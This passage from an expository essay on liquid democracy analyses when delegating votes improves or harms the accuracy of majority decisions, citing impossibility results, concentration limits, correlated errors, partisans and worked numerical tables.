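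In a large electorate, the centre decides the outcome once its share of the votes exceeds (2μ − 1)/(2μ), where μ is the accuracy of the rest. This threshold is 25 per cent if μ is 2/3, 17 per cent if μ is 0.6 and 4 per cent if μ is 0.52, so concentration is most dangerous where individual voters know least. Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate in a DAO held a median of 42 per cent of delegated votes. A delegate with that share of all votes cast would decide alone unless the rest had an accuracy above 0.86, even if the rest voted independently.

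### No local rule is safe everywhere

Kahng and colleagues prove that no sensible rule for delegating, such as having people delegate only rarely or only when they know several better judges, avoids this in every network. In their model, each voter knows some of the others and can recognise those whose accuracy exceeds her own by at least a fixed amount. She may delegate only to them, so every delegation goes to a better judge. A rule is local if her choice depends only on whom she knows and which of them she recognises as better.

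They ask for two properties. Positive gain means that, however large groups get, there are some in which the rule raises decision quality by at least a fixed amount. Do no harm means that the largest possible loss shrinks to zero as groups grow. Not delegating satisfies the second property but not the first. They prove that no local rule satisfies both.

The proof starts with a situation in which somebody delegates, which must exist if the rule ever helps. Suppose she knows *m* people, recognises *k* of them as better, and delegates with some probability above zero. Because the rule is local, everybody in that situation delegates with the same probability, whatever the rest of the electorate looks like. Kahng and colleagues construct a large electorate in which many people are in that situation and all recognise the same *k* people as better. They add unconnected voters whose accuracy they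 choose so that direct voting almost certainly succeeds, but only narrowly. After the delegations, the remaining independent votes no longer make up a majority, so the group is wrong if all *k* delegates are wrong. If each delegate has accuracy *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which doesn't shrink as the electorate grows.

The case of *k* = 1 shows why delegating rarely doesn't help. Suppose people who know a better judge delegate only one time in ten, and 10,000 people of accuracy 0.52 surround a centre of accuracy 0.8. Direct voting is right with probability 0.99997. Under the rule, about 1,000 people delegate to the centre, while the right alternative has an expected lead of only about 360 among the other 9,000. The centre therefore decides the vote, and the probability of a correct decision falls to 0.80. Ranking the better judges by accuracy wouldn't help either, because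 in the general construction they are all equally good.

More connections in a social network can leave fewer people voting once the delegations are complete, and the majority is then right less often. Strnad describes this result in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*.

### Limiting each delegate's votes

Rules that are not local can do better. Kahng and colleagues propose one in which a central planner repeatedly finds the voter whom most of the remaining people recognise as better, gives him their votes up to a limit, and removes everyone involved. A limit on its own is not enough. In their counterexample, *k* voters are always right, *k* − 1 are always wrong, and two others have accuracies of 1/3 and 2/3. The first two groups give the right alternative a lead of one vote, so it wins if at least one of the other two voters is right, which has probability 7/9. If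 the weaker of the two delegates to the stronger, the right alternative wins only if the stronger is right, so the probability falls to 2/3.

This is the calculation for a single transfer with the margin of the rest fixed at +1. The transfer can't correct a wrong decision, because the rest never lean towards the wrong alternative. It makes a correct decision wrong whenever the delegate is wrong and the delegator is right, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A larger electorate doesn't reduce this probability, since the additional voters always cancel out and every election is close.

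Kahng and colleagues therefore assume that everybody's accuracy is at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, which makes votes vary and close results rare. Under that assumption, their planner's rule has both properties if the limit grows with the number of voters *n*, but more slowly than the square root of log *n*. For a million voters, that square root is 3.7. As Strnad points out, each delegate could hold only a handful of votes even with millions of voters.

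The proof treats lopsided and close elections separately. If the expected result under direct voting is far from even, the limited delegations can't turn an almost certain success into a failure. If the expected result is close and many people delegate, the rise in average accuracy outweighs the extra noise. If it is close and few people delegate, the noise hardly changes.

### Delegations that help only together

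*A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) strengthens the impossibility result. It shows that a local rule's probability of producing the correct decision can be almost ½ lower than that of the better of two simple methods, direct voting and having everybody delegate to one person. The construction has a guru, many followers who know only the guru, and partisans whose votes are certain. The partisans determine how many of the followers' votes the right alternative needs.

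If the correct side needs every follower's vote to win, the followers should delegate, because at least one of a large number voting independently is almost certain to be wrong. If it needs slightly fewer votes than the number of followers expected to vote correctly, they should all vote. Followers can't see the partisans, so a local rule has to prescribe the same probability of delegating in both cases, and no probability works well in both.

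Caragiannis and Micha also question the assumption that votes should move only to better judges. In one example, 100 of 201 voters are always wrong. Of the other 101, one has accuracy 0.98 and the rest have 0.99. The right alternative wins only if all 101 vote for it, which happens with probability 0.36 under direct voting. If the 100 voters with accuracy 0.99 all delegate to the slightly less accurate one, the right alternative wins with probability 0.98. The example relies on voters who are always wrong and who could reverse their judgements.

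Their five-voter example has no such voters. The voters' accuracies, in order, are 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The fourth voter can delegate to the second or the third, and the fifth only to the third.

| Delegations | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.795 |
| Fourth to second | 0.675 |
| Fourth to third | 0.775 |
| Fifth to third | 0.790 |
| Fourth and fifth to third | 0.700 |
| Fourth to second and fifth to third | 0.850 |

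No single delegation helps, but two together raise quality by 0.055, even though one of them moves a vote from a voter of accuracy 0.6 to one who is guessing. Suppose the fifth voter has already delegated to the third, who now has two votes. The first voter is always right, so before the second and fourth voters are counted, the right alternative either leads by three or trails by one. The fourth voter's delegation to the second matters only if those two disagree. It can't overturn a lead of three, but when the right alternative trails by one, it corrects the decision if the second voter is right, so it can only help. If the fifth voter had kept her vote, the right alternative would usually have led by one at that point, and the same delegation could have overturned that lead.

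The first voter is never wrong, so the others would do best to delegate to her, and the example works only because the network prevents this. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022), a reply to Caragiannis and Micha, accepts that delegating to the best-informed person available is not always best, but points out that examples of this kind involve close votes.

Even a planner who knew the network and everybody's accuracy would have trouble finding the best delegations. Caragiannis and Micha prove that getting within 1/16 of the best possible decision quality is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing this would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult search problems. In the electorates they construct, one voter is always right and everybody else guesses. If the guessers' votes end up in two equal blocks, the right alternative wins when either block's holder guesses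 correctly, which has probability 3/4. Any other arrangement gives at most 11/16. Whether the network allows two equal blocks depends on whether a logical formula built into it can be true, which is hard to determine. Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2021) also found, in *When Can Liquid Democracy Unveil the Truth?*, that good approximations to this problem are hard to compute.

### When large groups can delegate safely

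These results concern the worst possible networks. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), which reported the experiments with groups of acquaintances described earlier, analyzes what usually happens. In its model, each voter's accuracy is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and anybody may delegate to anybody else. Chance determines who delegates and to whom, with probabilities that can depend on accuracy. Delegates may pass votes on, and votes caught in a loop count as wrong.

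They prove that delegation does no harm in large groups if two conditions hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows:

- the largest number of votes that anybody holds becomes a vanishing share of the total;
- the average accuracy behind the votes, counting a delegated vote at the accuracy of the person who casts it, rises by at least a fixed amount.

The first condition keeps the result close to what average accuracy predicts. If nobody holds more than C of the *n* votes, the variance of the number of right votes is at most about *n*C/4. The standard deviation of the share of right votes is then at most about ½√(C/*n*), which shrinks to zero if C/*n* does. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) derive a variance bound of this kind in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, an earlier version of the paper, by noting that the variance is greatest when the votes are in as few blocks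 as possible.

To see what this means for the margin, suppose delegates of accuracy 0.55 hold a million votes in equal blocks.

| Votes per delegate | Expected lead for the right alternative | Standard deviation of the lead | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 31,000 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 315,000 | 0.62 |

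If a delegate with 1,000 votes changes her mind, the lead moves by 2,000, which is small compared with the expected lead of 100,000. A delegate with 100,000 votes moves it by 200,000 and can reverse the result on her own. The expected lead is the same in every row, so the loss comes entirely from the size of the voting blocks.

The second condition deals with electorates whose average accuracy is close to one half, where the expected lead is small and extra noise could make the decision worse. If delegation raises average accuracy by a fixed amount, the average either was clearly below one half before or is clearly above one half afterwards. If it was clearly below before, direct voting was almost certain to be wrong, so delegation could hardly make the decision worse. If it is clearly above afterwards, delegation is almost certain to produce the right decision.

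Berinsky and colleagues also prove that delegation can bring a large gain, but only if average accuracy is below one half before delegation and above it afterwards. If everybody is right at least half the time, as assumed so far, a large group whose accuracies come from a continuous distribution is almost certain to be right under direct voting, so delegation can at best do as well.

### How votes spread in three models

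Berinsky and colleagues verify the conditions for three patterns of behaviour, each for any continuous distribution of accuracy.

In upward delegation, everyone except the best judge delegates with the same probability, to a randomly chosen better judge. Many chains of delegation end with the best judge, and a formula in the proof gives the number of votes she can expect, roughly *n* to the power of the delegation probability. In an electorate of a million, she can expect about 1,100 votes if half the people delegate and about 260,000 if nine in ten do. Her share falls towards zero as the electorate grows, as the theorem requires, but when nine in ten delegate, an electorate ten times as large reduces it by only a fifth, so a "sufficiently large" electorate can be larger than any real one.

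In confidence-based delegation, less accurate people are more likely to delegate, and they choose their delegates at random. Average accuracy rises because the people who still vote are more accurate than average. Votes stay dispersed because chains of delegation soon end when the fraction *f* of people who delegate is below 1. Each person receives *f* delegations on average, each of those delegators has received *f* in turn, and so on. The average voter therefore casts 1/(1 − *f*) votes, or two if half the people delegate. The largest number of votes anyone holds grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the electorate's size.

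The same logarithmic limit holds in the general model, where everyone is equally likely to delegate and better judges are somewhat more likely, but never certain, to receive votes.

In the confidence-based model, delegation does no harm compared with direct voting, but the group would do at least as well if the people who delegate abstained instead, provided that those who still vote are right more than half the time on average. This follows from the result of Gersbach and colleagues, which applies because the delegated votes go to random people. The benefit comes from the weaker judges withdrawing, and giving their votes to random people only adds noise.

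### What the experiments found about concentration

Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments with 168 participants in groups of 14 to 50. The results fit the confidence-based and general models better than the upward delegation model. Participants delegated 47 per cent of the time. They delegated more often on topics they knew less about, though the correlation was weak (−0.17), and they tended to choose better judges, but not always. Of those who voted, 15 per cent had received one delegation, 6 per cent two, and about 5 per cent five or more.

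Votes became highly concentrated in only one of 32 cases, although in one experiment a single participant received more than half the votes. As a rule of thumb, the number of people who together controlled half the votes was the square root of the group's size, or about seven in a group of 50. The theorem gives no figure for groups that small. People on public platforms can often see one another's delegations as they form, but these participants did not. In the Pirate Party, a linguistics professor collected so many votes that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his vote "was like a decree".

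The theorem also requires delegates to err independently, so that the mistakes of a thousand of them mostly cancel. This condition fails if they all rely on the same public information. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) examines this case, in which a delegation may raise accuracy under one public signal and lower it under another.

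## When accuracy is uncertain, errors are shared or interests differ

The odds condition assumes that each voter's accuracy is known, that voters err independently, and that all want the right answer. Dropping any of these assumptions changes how often close elections occur, who is right in them, or both.

### Close elections when nobody knows the others' accuracy

In an electorate of 1,001 voters with accuracy 0.6, one ballot decides the election about three times in 100 billion. That figure holds only if every voter's accuracy is exactly 0.6. But some questions are harder than others, and nobody knows beforehand how many voters will get a given one right. If there is a real chance that their accuracy on a question is close to one half, nearly all the probability that one ballot decides the election comes from that possibility.

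Good and Mayer showed in 1975 how to calculate the chance of a tie in this case. Let *f* be the probability density of the other voters' accuracy μ, so that *f*(½) measures how much probability lies near one half. In an odd electorate of *n* voters, the chance that the others tie is roughly

T ≈ *f*(½)/*n*.

The earlier formula for T gives the chance of a tie at each value of μ, and its graph is a peak centred on one half with an area of exactly 1/*n*. The peak narrows as the electorate grows, until only the density at one half matters. If μ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then *f*(½) = 1 and T is exactly 1/*n*. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) explains that this is because every number of votes for one alternative, from 0 to *n* − 1, is equally likely, and only one of those *n* numbers gives a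 tie.

With 1,001 voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about one in a thousand when their accuracy is uncertain. This is lower than the one in 40 for voters known to be guessing, but higher than the near-zero chance for voters known to have accuracy 0.6.

Few people noticed the result. Chamberlain and Rothschild rediscovered it in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981), and Fischer complained in *The Probability of Being Decisive* (1999) that most calculations of the previous twenty years had assumed that voters know in advance how many people will vote for each candidate. In *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout* (2012), Myatt gives the chance as *f*(½)/2*n*, which is half as large because he compares voting with staying at home, and one extra ballot can only make or break a tie.

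Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, derived a lower bound that doesn't require knowing *f*. If the distribution of vote shares has a single peak, the chance of deciding the election is at least the underdog's chance of winning divided by *n*/2. With a million voters and an underdog who wins one time in ten, the bound is one in five million. The bound is useful only if the underdog has a real chance. Andrew Gelman, discussing it in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), gives the example of California, where 15 to 20 million people vote in a presidential election but the chance of a tie is far below one in 20 million because everyone knows who will carry the state.

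### What a one-vote lead is worth when accuracy is unknown

A single transfer in an odd electorate helps if odds(*p*) exceeds odds(*q*) times the ratio of Pr(D = +1) to Pr(D = −1). That ratio is odds(μ) if μ is known. Myatt finds it worrying that the standard model can give two nearly identical results very different probabilities. He proves that when support is uncertain, the two one-vote margins become equally likely as the electorate grows.

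For example, suppose that beliefs about μ follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution, a hump-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with mean 0.6. Each right vote adds one to the first number, and each wrong vote adds one to the second. If the rest are 99 people who split 50 to 49, setting aside one vote from the larger side leaves the other 98 split 49 to 49. That split changes the distribution to Beta(55, 53), so the vote set aside has only a 55/108 = 0.509 chance of being right. The odds that a one-vote lead favors the right alternative are therefore only 55 to 53, instead of the 3 to 2 they would be if μ were known to be 0.6.

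If the delegate's accuracy is 0.7, the delegator's break-even accuracy rises from 0.609 to 0.692. The table gives the break-even accuracy for other electorates, with *p* still 0.7 and the same beliefs about the other voters.

| Voters | Pr(D = +1) / Pr(D = −1) | Break-even accuracy of the delegator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 1.25 | 0.651 |
| 21 | 1.15 | 0.669 |
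| 101 | 1.04 | 0.692 |
| 1,001 | 1.004 | 0.699 |

In a large electorate, the simple rule of delegating to anyone more accurate than oneself is almost correct. With an odd number of voters, the size of the electorate affects whether transferring a vote helps or hurts the majority decision when μ is uncertain, but not when μ is known.

Uncertainty about μ also increases the gains from delegation. With 101 voters, delegation by a voter of accuracy 0.55 raises decision quality by 0.0027, compared with 0.0006 when μ is known to be 0.6. For a delegator of accuracy 0.65, a loss of 0.0004 becomes a gain of 0.0008. With 1,001 voters, uncertainty raises the gain for a delegator of accuracy 0.55 from two in a trillion to about 0.0003.

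The limit on how many votes one delegate should hold loosens even more. If the delegate already casts 10 of the 101 votes, another vote matters only when the remaining 90 people oppose the delegate by 50 to 40. If each of them is known to have accuracy 0.6, that majority is 58 times as likely to be right as wrong, and nobody should delegate. Under the Beta(6, 4) beliefs it is only 1.5 times as likely to be right, because a 50–40 split is mostly a sign that the question is hard. The break-even accuracy is then 0.609, the same as for a first transfer among voters of known accuracy.

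This calculation favours delegation partly because Beta(6, 4) puts μ below one half about a quarter of the time, which allows for a mostly misled electorate. If μ is instead equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, the break-even accuracy with 101 voters is 0.665.

The other assumption, that *p* and *q* are the same for every question, is harder to defend. A question that divides the electorate may also be hard for the delegate. Suppose a delegate is right 70 per cent of the time overall but only 55 per cent of the time on questions where everyone else is guessing. A voter who is right 60 per cent of the time on those questions should keep her vote. Her choice should depend on the delegate's accuracy on questions that produce close votes, and a good overall record may be a poor guide to that.

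### Errors that voters share

Uncertainty about accuracy is one way errors become correlated. Judgements may be independent once the difficulty of a question is known, but until then one voter's mistake is evidence that others are mistaken too. If beliefs about accuracy follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution, the correlation between two votes is 1/11.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of economists who advise a government at the end of 2007 on whether a recession is imminent. They never communicate, but they all see the same misleadingly healthy bank balance sheets and use the same theories, so they tend to be wrong together. Their judgements are independent only given these common causes. A larger group of such advisers is still better than a smaller one, but even a very large group can be wrong.

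This suggests extending the formula for the gain by calculating the gain in each circumstance that voters share and averaging the results. Circumstances in which the other voters are almost evenly split have a large effect on the average, while those in which they lean heavily to one side have almost none.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) connects this with the usual measure of correlation. In its initial model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses her own judgement. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². At accuracy 0.6, a large group stays reliable only if π is below one sixth, which means a correlation below 0.03. Likewise, a single delegate begins to decide a large election among voters of accuracy 0.6 when she holds one sixth of the votes. In both cases, a sixth of the votes depend on one person's judgement,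 and the other votes can only just outweigh them when that person is wrong.

A single correlation figure is not enough to tell whether delegation helps. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews the literature on correlated votes and finds that positive correlation generally weakens majorities, while negative correlation can strengthen them. It also describes Kaniovski's 2010 point that the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can produce very different results. The table illustrates this for the group of five. In every column, the three other voters have accuracy 0.6 and any two of them are uncorrelated. The delegate has accuracy 0.7, the delegator has 0.55, and both judge independently of the three.

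| | Fully independent | Errors come singly or all together | Errors rarely leave a wide lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| Two right | 0.432 | 0.720 | 0.240 |
| One right | 0.288 | 0 | 0.480 |
| None right | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Majority of the three is right | 0.648 | 0.840 | 0.520 |
| Gain from the transfer | +0.019 | −0.119 | +0.112 |

In the middle column, a two-to-one lead is always right, so the transfer can only do harm. In the last column, such a lead is wrong two times out of three, so the group does better when the delegate overrules it. These are the most extreme patterns possible with uncorrelated pairs, and real groups are probably closer to the first column. But even a voter who knew everybody's accuracy and every pairwise correlation could not be sure whether to delegate.

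The effect of shared errors depends on who shares them. If a delegator gets her opinions partly from her delegate, delegating reduces decision quality less, because less of her judgement is her own. Suppose a voter adopts the delegate's view half the time and otherwise uses her own judgement, which has an accuracy of 0.6. If the delegate's accuracy is 0.7, her overall accuracy is 0.65. In the group of five, a voter with an independent accuracy of 0.65 would lower decision quality by 0.014 by delegating, but this voter raises it by 0.001. She disagrees with the delegate only when she uses her own judgement, and its accuracy of 0.6 is just under the break-even of 0.609, below which delegating helps.

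Delegation is usually also the better choice when the other voters share errors with one another, because a lead among people who rely on the same source is weaker evidence than a lead among independent judges. This was the case when one person held all three opposing votes, and it is also why a one-vote lead is such weak evidence when μ is unknown.

Errors that delegates share undo the benefit of spreading votes widely. Among a million people of accuracy 0.55 who cast one vote each, a correlation of 0.01 between any two of them raises the standard deviation of the lead from about 1,000 to about 99,000. Independent delegates with 10,000 votes each would produce the same standard deviation. Limiting the number of votes per delegate does not prevent this effect of shared errors.

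The size of the groups that share opinions also affects how often close votes occur. Le Breton and colleagues divide an electorate into groups, each with its own random leaning. If everyone belongs to a couple, a voter's chance of deciding the election is about 0.69/√*n*, compared with 0.80/√*n* if each voter flips a coin. With about 100,000 voters, these chances are one in 458 and one in 396. If the number of groups stays small as the electorate grows, the chance is of order 1/*n*.

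They also report a test that Lionel Penrose published in 1952. If people voted by independent coin flips, the square of the winner's lead would on average equal the number of voters. In 26 American presidential elections the square was much larger, so Penrose concluded that Americans voted in blocs.

### News that arrives after the delegation

DAO token holders may choose a delegate before a security audit comes out and vote after it. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* models this with a binary public signal that arrives between delegation and voting. Each voter has one accuracy for each value of the signal. Given the signal, votes are independent.

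One of the two fallacies the paper describes, the fallacy of averaging, is to choose a delegate by accuracy averaged over the two signals. In the paper's example, both signals are equally likely and ordinary voters have accuracy 0.6 under either. One voter has accuracy 1 under one signal and 0.4 under the other, an average of 0.7. If everybody else delegates to this voter, the group is right with probability 0.7, whereas a large group voting directly is almost certain to be right.

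The loss in this example comes from giving all the votes to one person. The group would do just as badly if everybody delegated to a voter with accuracy 0.7 under both signals, so the example does not isolate the effect of the signal. For a single transfer, averaging the delegate's accuracy over the signals is harmless as long as the signal affects nobody else.

Choosing a delegate by average accuracy is a mistake when a shared signal also changes how close the election is. Suppose 101 people vote after reading a report that is equally likely to be sound or misleading. The delegator has accuracy 0.55 either way, and the 99 others have 0.7 after a sound report and 0.5 after a misleading one. She can choose a steady delegate with accuracy 0.7 in both cases or a volatile one with accuracy 1 after a sound report and 0.4 after a misleading one. Both average 0.7, but delegating to the steady one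 raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.006, while delegating to the volatile one lowers it by 0.006. After a sound report, the others almost always reach the correct decision on their own, so nearly all the close votes follow a misleading report, when the volatile delegate is less accurate than the delegator. The most harmful delegates are therefore those who are misled by the same things as the rest of the electorate.

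For the same reason, it can help to delegate to somebody with lower average accuracy. In the paper's second example, half the voters are steady, with accuracy 0.6 under both signals. The other half are volatile, with accuracy 0.3 under the first signal and 1 under the second, for a higher average of 0.65. Under direct voting, a large group is almost certainly wrong after the first signal, when average accuracy is 0.45, and almost certainly right after the second, when it is 0.8. If each volatile voter delegates to a different steady one, accuracy is 0.6 under both signals and the group is almost certainly right either way. Delegation raises accuracy after the first signal and lowers it after the second, when the group had more than it needed.

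The fallacy of the excluded middle is to treat every possible delegate who isn't clearly better as clearly worse. A cautious rule allows delegation only to people who are better by some margin under both signals. This is safe on average but may leave hardly anyone to delegate to. A second rule in the paper also accepts people who are better by at least α under one signal and worse by at most β under the other, and it chooses at random which signal to favour. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05 for both signals, the expected accuracy of the delegated vote rises under both as long as the rule favours each signal more than a third of the time. The majority can still do worse if delegation concentrates too many votes in a few people.

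The paper's rules all require voters to know how they compare with each possible delegate under each signal, and the paper leaves open how they might learn this. Letting voters take back their delegated votes after the news arrives solves part of the problem, but they then have to follow the news themselves.

### Partisans

Dhillon and colleagues consider electorates that mix partisans, who back one side whatever the facts, with truth-seekers, who want the right alternative. Success can then be measured by the probability that the right alternative wins or by the probability that the group chooses the alternative most voters would prefer if they knew the facts.

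Whatever raises the chance that the right alternative wins also raises the chance that the majority gets what it would want if it knew which alternative was right. If one side's surplus of partisans is larger than the number of truth-seekers, that side wins however the truth-seekers vote, and most voters prefer it. Otherwise, at least half the voters are either truth-seekers or partisans of the right alternative, and all of them would want it to win. With three partisans for A, one for B and five truth-seekers, six of the nine voters would prefer B if B were right.

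Partisans make the truth-seekers' votes count for less, and a surplus of partisans on one side also shifts the margin at which a transfer matters. Suppose two partisans of A join the group of five with accuracies 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If A is right, it wins when at least two of the five judge correctly, but if B is right, it wins only when at least four do. The table gives decision quality for three choices by the voter of accuracy 0.65.

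| Her choice | If A is right | If B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as she judges | 0.935 | 0.390 | 0.662 |
| Delegates to the best judge | 0.894 | 0.454 | 0.674 |
| Always votes for B | 0.850 | 0.518 | 0.684 |

Without the partisans, the same transfer lowered decision quality from 0.734 to 0.720. With them, it raises quality by 0.012. The transfer helps when B is right and the group is short of correct votes, and this gain outweighs the loss when A is right and the group has more correct votes than it needs. Always voting for B does even better, because it cancels one partisan's vote.

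Dhillon and colleagues show that if there are enough uninformed truth-seekers, some can cancel out the larger partisan group's extra votes while others delegate to the experts. But the voters have to agree on who does which. In one example, three partisans of A and one of B vote alongside an infallible expert and four less informed truth-seekers. Without delegation, two of the four must vote for B and the other two must abstain. With delegation, all four can give their votes to the expert, who then casts five of the nine votes.

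Talking before the vote helps less when some voters are partisans. As Dhillon and colleagues point out, a partisan of A will report whatever makes A look right, so the reports become less informative.

### Delegating to somebody with other interests

The expert in that example is known to be a truth-seeker. Delegators who can't tell who is a partisan may give their votes to one. For a single transfer, the odds condition still applies if *p* is the probability that the delegate votes for the alternative that is right for the delegator. Suppose a delegator has accuracy 0.55 and the rest have 0.6, so *p* has to exceed 0.647. If the delegate could be either an expert of accuracy 0.9 or an opponent who always votes against the delegator's interest, the delegator should transfer her vote only if the chance of an opponent is below 28 per cent. If the delegate could instead be either the same expert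 or a partisan who is equally likely to favour either side, she can accept a chance of a partisan of up to 63 per cent, because such a partisan is right half the time.

Dhillon and colleagues use an example of this second kind to show that delegation can help even when nobody knows anyone's type. The first of three voters is a partisan of an unknown side. Each of the other two may be perfectly informed, uninformed or a partisan of either side. An uninformed voter delegates to the other of these two. If that person is informed, the right alternative wins for certain, instead of with probability 0.75. If that person is a partisan or is also uninformed, the group is right half the time whether or not she delegates. Delegating does no harm in these cases because the uninformed voter has no information to give up and the possible partisans are equally likely to favour either side. The first condition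 fails if the delegator is well informed, and the second fails if most of the people seeking delegations belong to one side.

The harm from delegating to an opponent who is certain to vote for the wrong alternative depends mainly on *w*, the number of votes the opponent already holds. The transfer changes the result only when the delegator is right and the remaining voters favour the right alternative by exactly *w* votes. Her own vote would then have defeated the opponent's block, and giving it away makes the opponent win. Delegating therefore lowers the chance of a correct decision by *q* × Pr(D = +*w*). The table shows this loss for an electorate with 101 votes, in which the delegator has accuracy 0.55 and everyone else except the opponent has accuracy 0.6.

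| Votes the opponent already holds | Fall in the chance of a right decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.029 |
| 17 | 0.049 |
| 25 | 0.026 |
| 33 | 0.003 |

Delegating to an opponent lowers the chance of a right decision most when the opponent's block is about as large as the lead the other voters are expected to have, which is 16.6 votes when the opponent holds 17. An opponent with few votes usually loses even with one more, and an opponent with 33 usually wins without it. When the opponent holds 17, abstaining instead of delegating would lower the chance by only 0.0045, a tenth as much. A voter who is guessing would not lower it at all by abstaining, but would still lower it by 0.045 by delegating to the opponent.

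### Welfare when there is no right answer

If a decision is purely a matter of taste, each voter knows what she wants, so her accuracy in the model is 1. Delegating instead of voting herself saves her effort but can only lower her chance of getting what she wants. It still gives her a better chance than abstaining if the delegate agrees with her more than half the time. Pirate Party members who delegated had earlier agreed with their delegates on 61 per cent of proposals. If that rate also holds in tied votes, a delegated vote is worth 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 of a vote that the delegator casts herself.

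Voters with differing interests have reason to look for delegates who share their preferences. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) analyses voters who set a default delegate for an ongoing stream of decisions, choosing one so that their votes reach like-minded people. These choices tend to create delegation loops. The paper presents the loops as a natural result of rational behaviour, whereas many models of a single decision treat them as a failure.

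Gersbach and colleagues originally built their model of random delegation for decisions in which voters' preferences differ and delegators don't know which alternative any voter prefers. Where delegation lowers decision quality in the common-interest version, here it makes the side with fewer expected supporters among the voters win more often. They worry about this in blockchains, where that side may consist of people who want to disrupt the system. The measure counts only the preferences of those who vote, so it doesn't show whether delegators are better or worse off.

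Counting supporters also ignores how much they care. Suppose 60 people would each gain one unit of welfare from A and 40 would each gain three from B. Most people prefer A, but B produces twice as much total welfare, 120 units against 60. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* shows that if voting is voluntary and takes some effort, majority rule in large elections chooses the alternative with the greater total welfare, because people with more at stake are more likely to vote. Delegation could weaken this effect. If delegating a vote takes almost no effort, the 60 people who care a little can have their votes counted as easily as the 40 who care a lot, and A wins.
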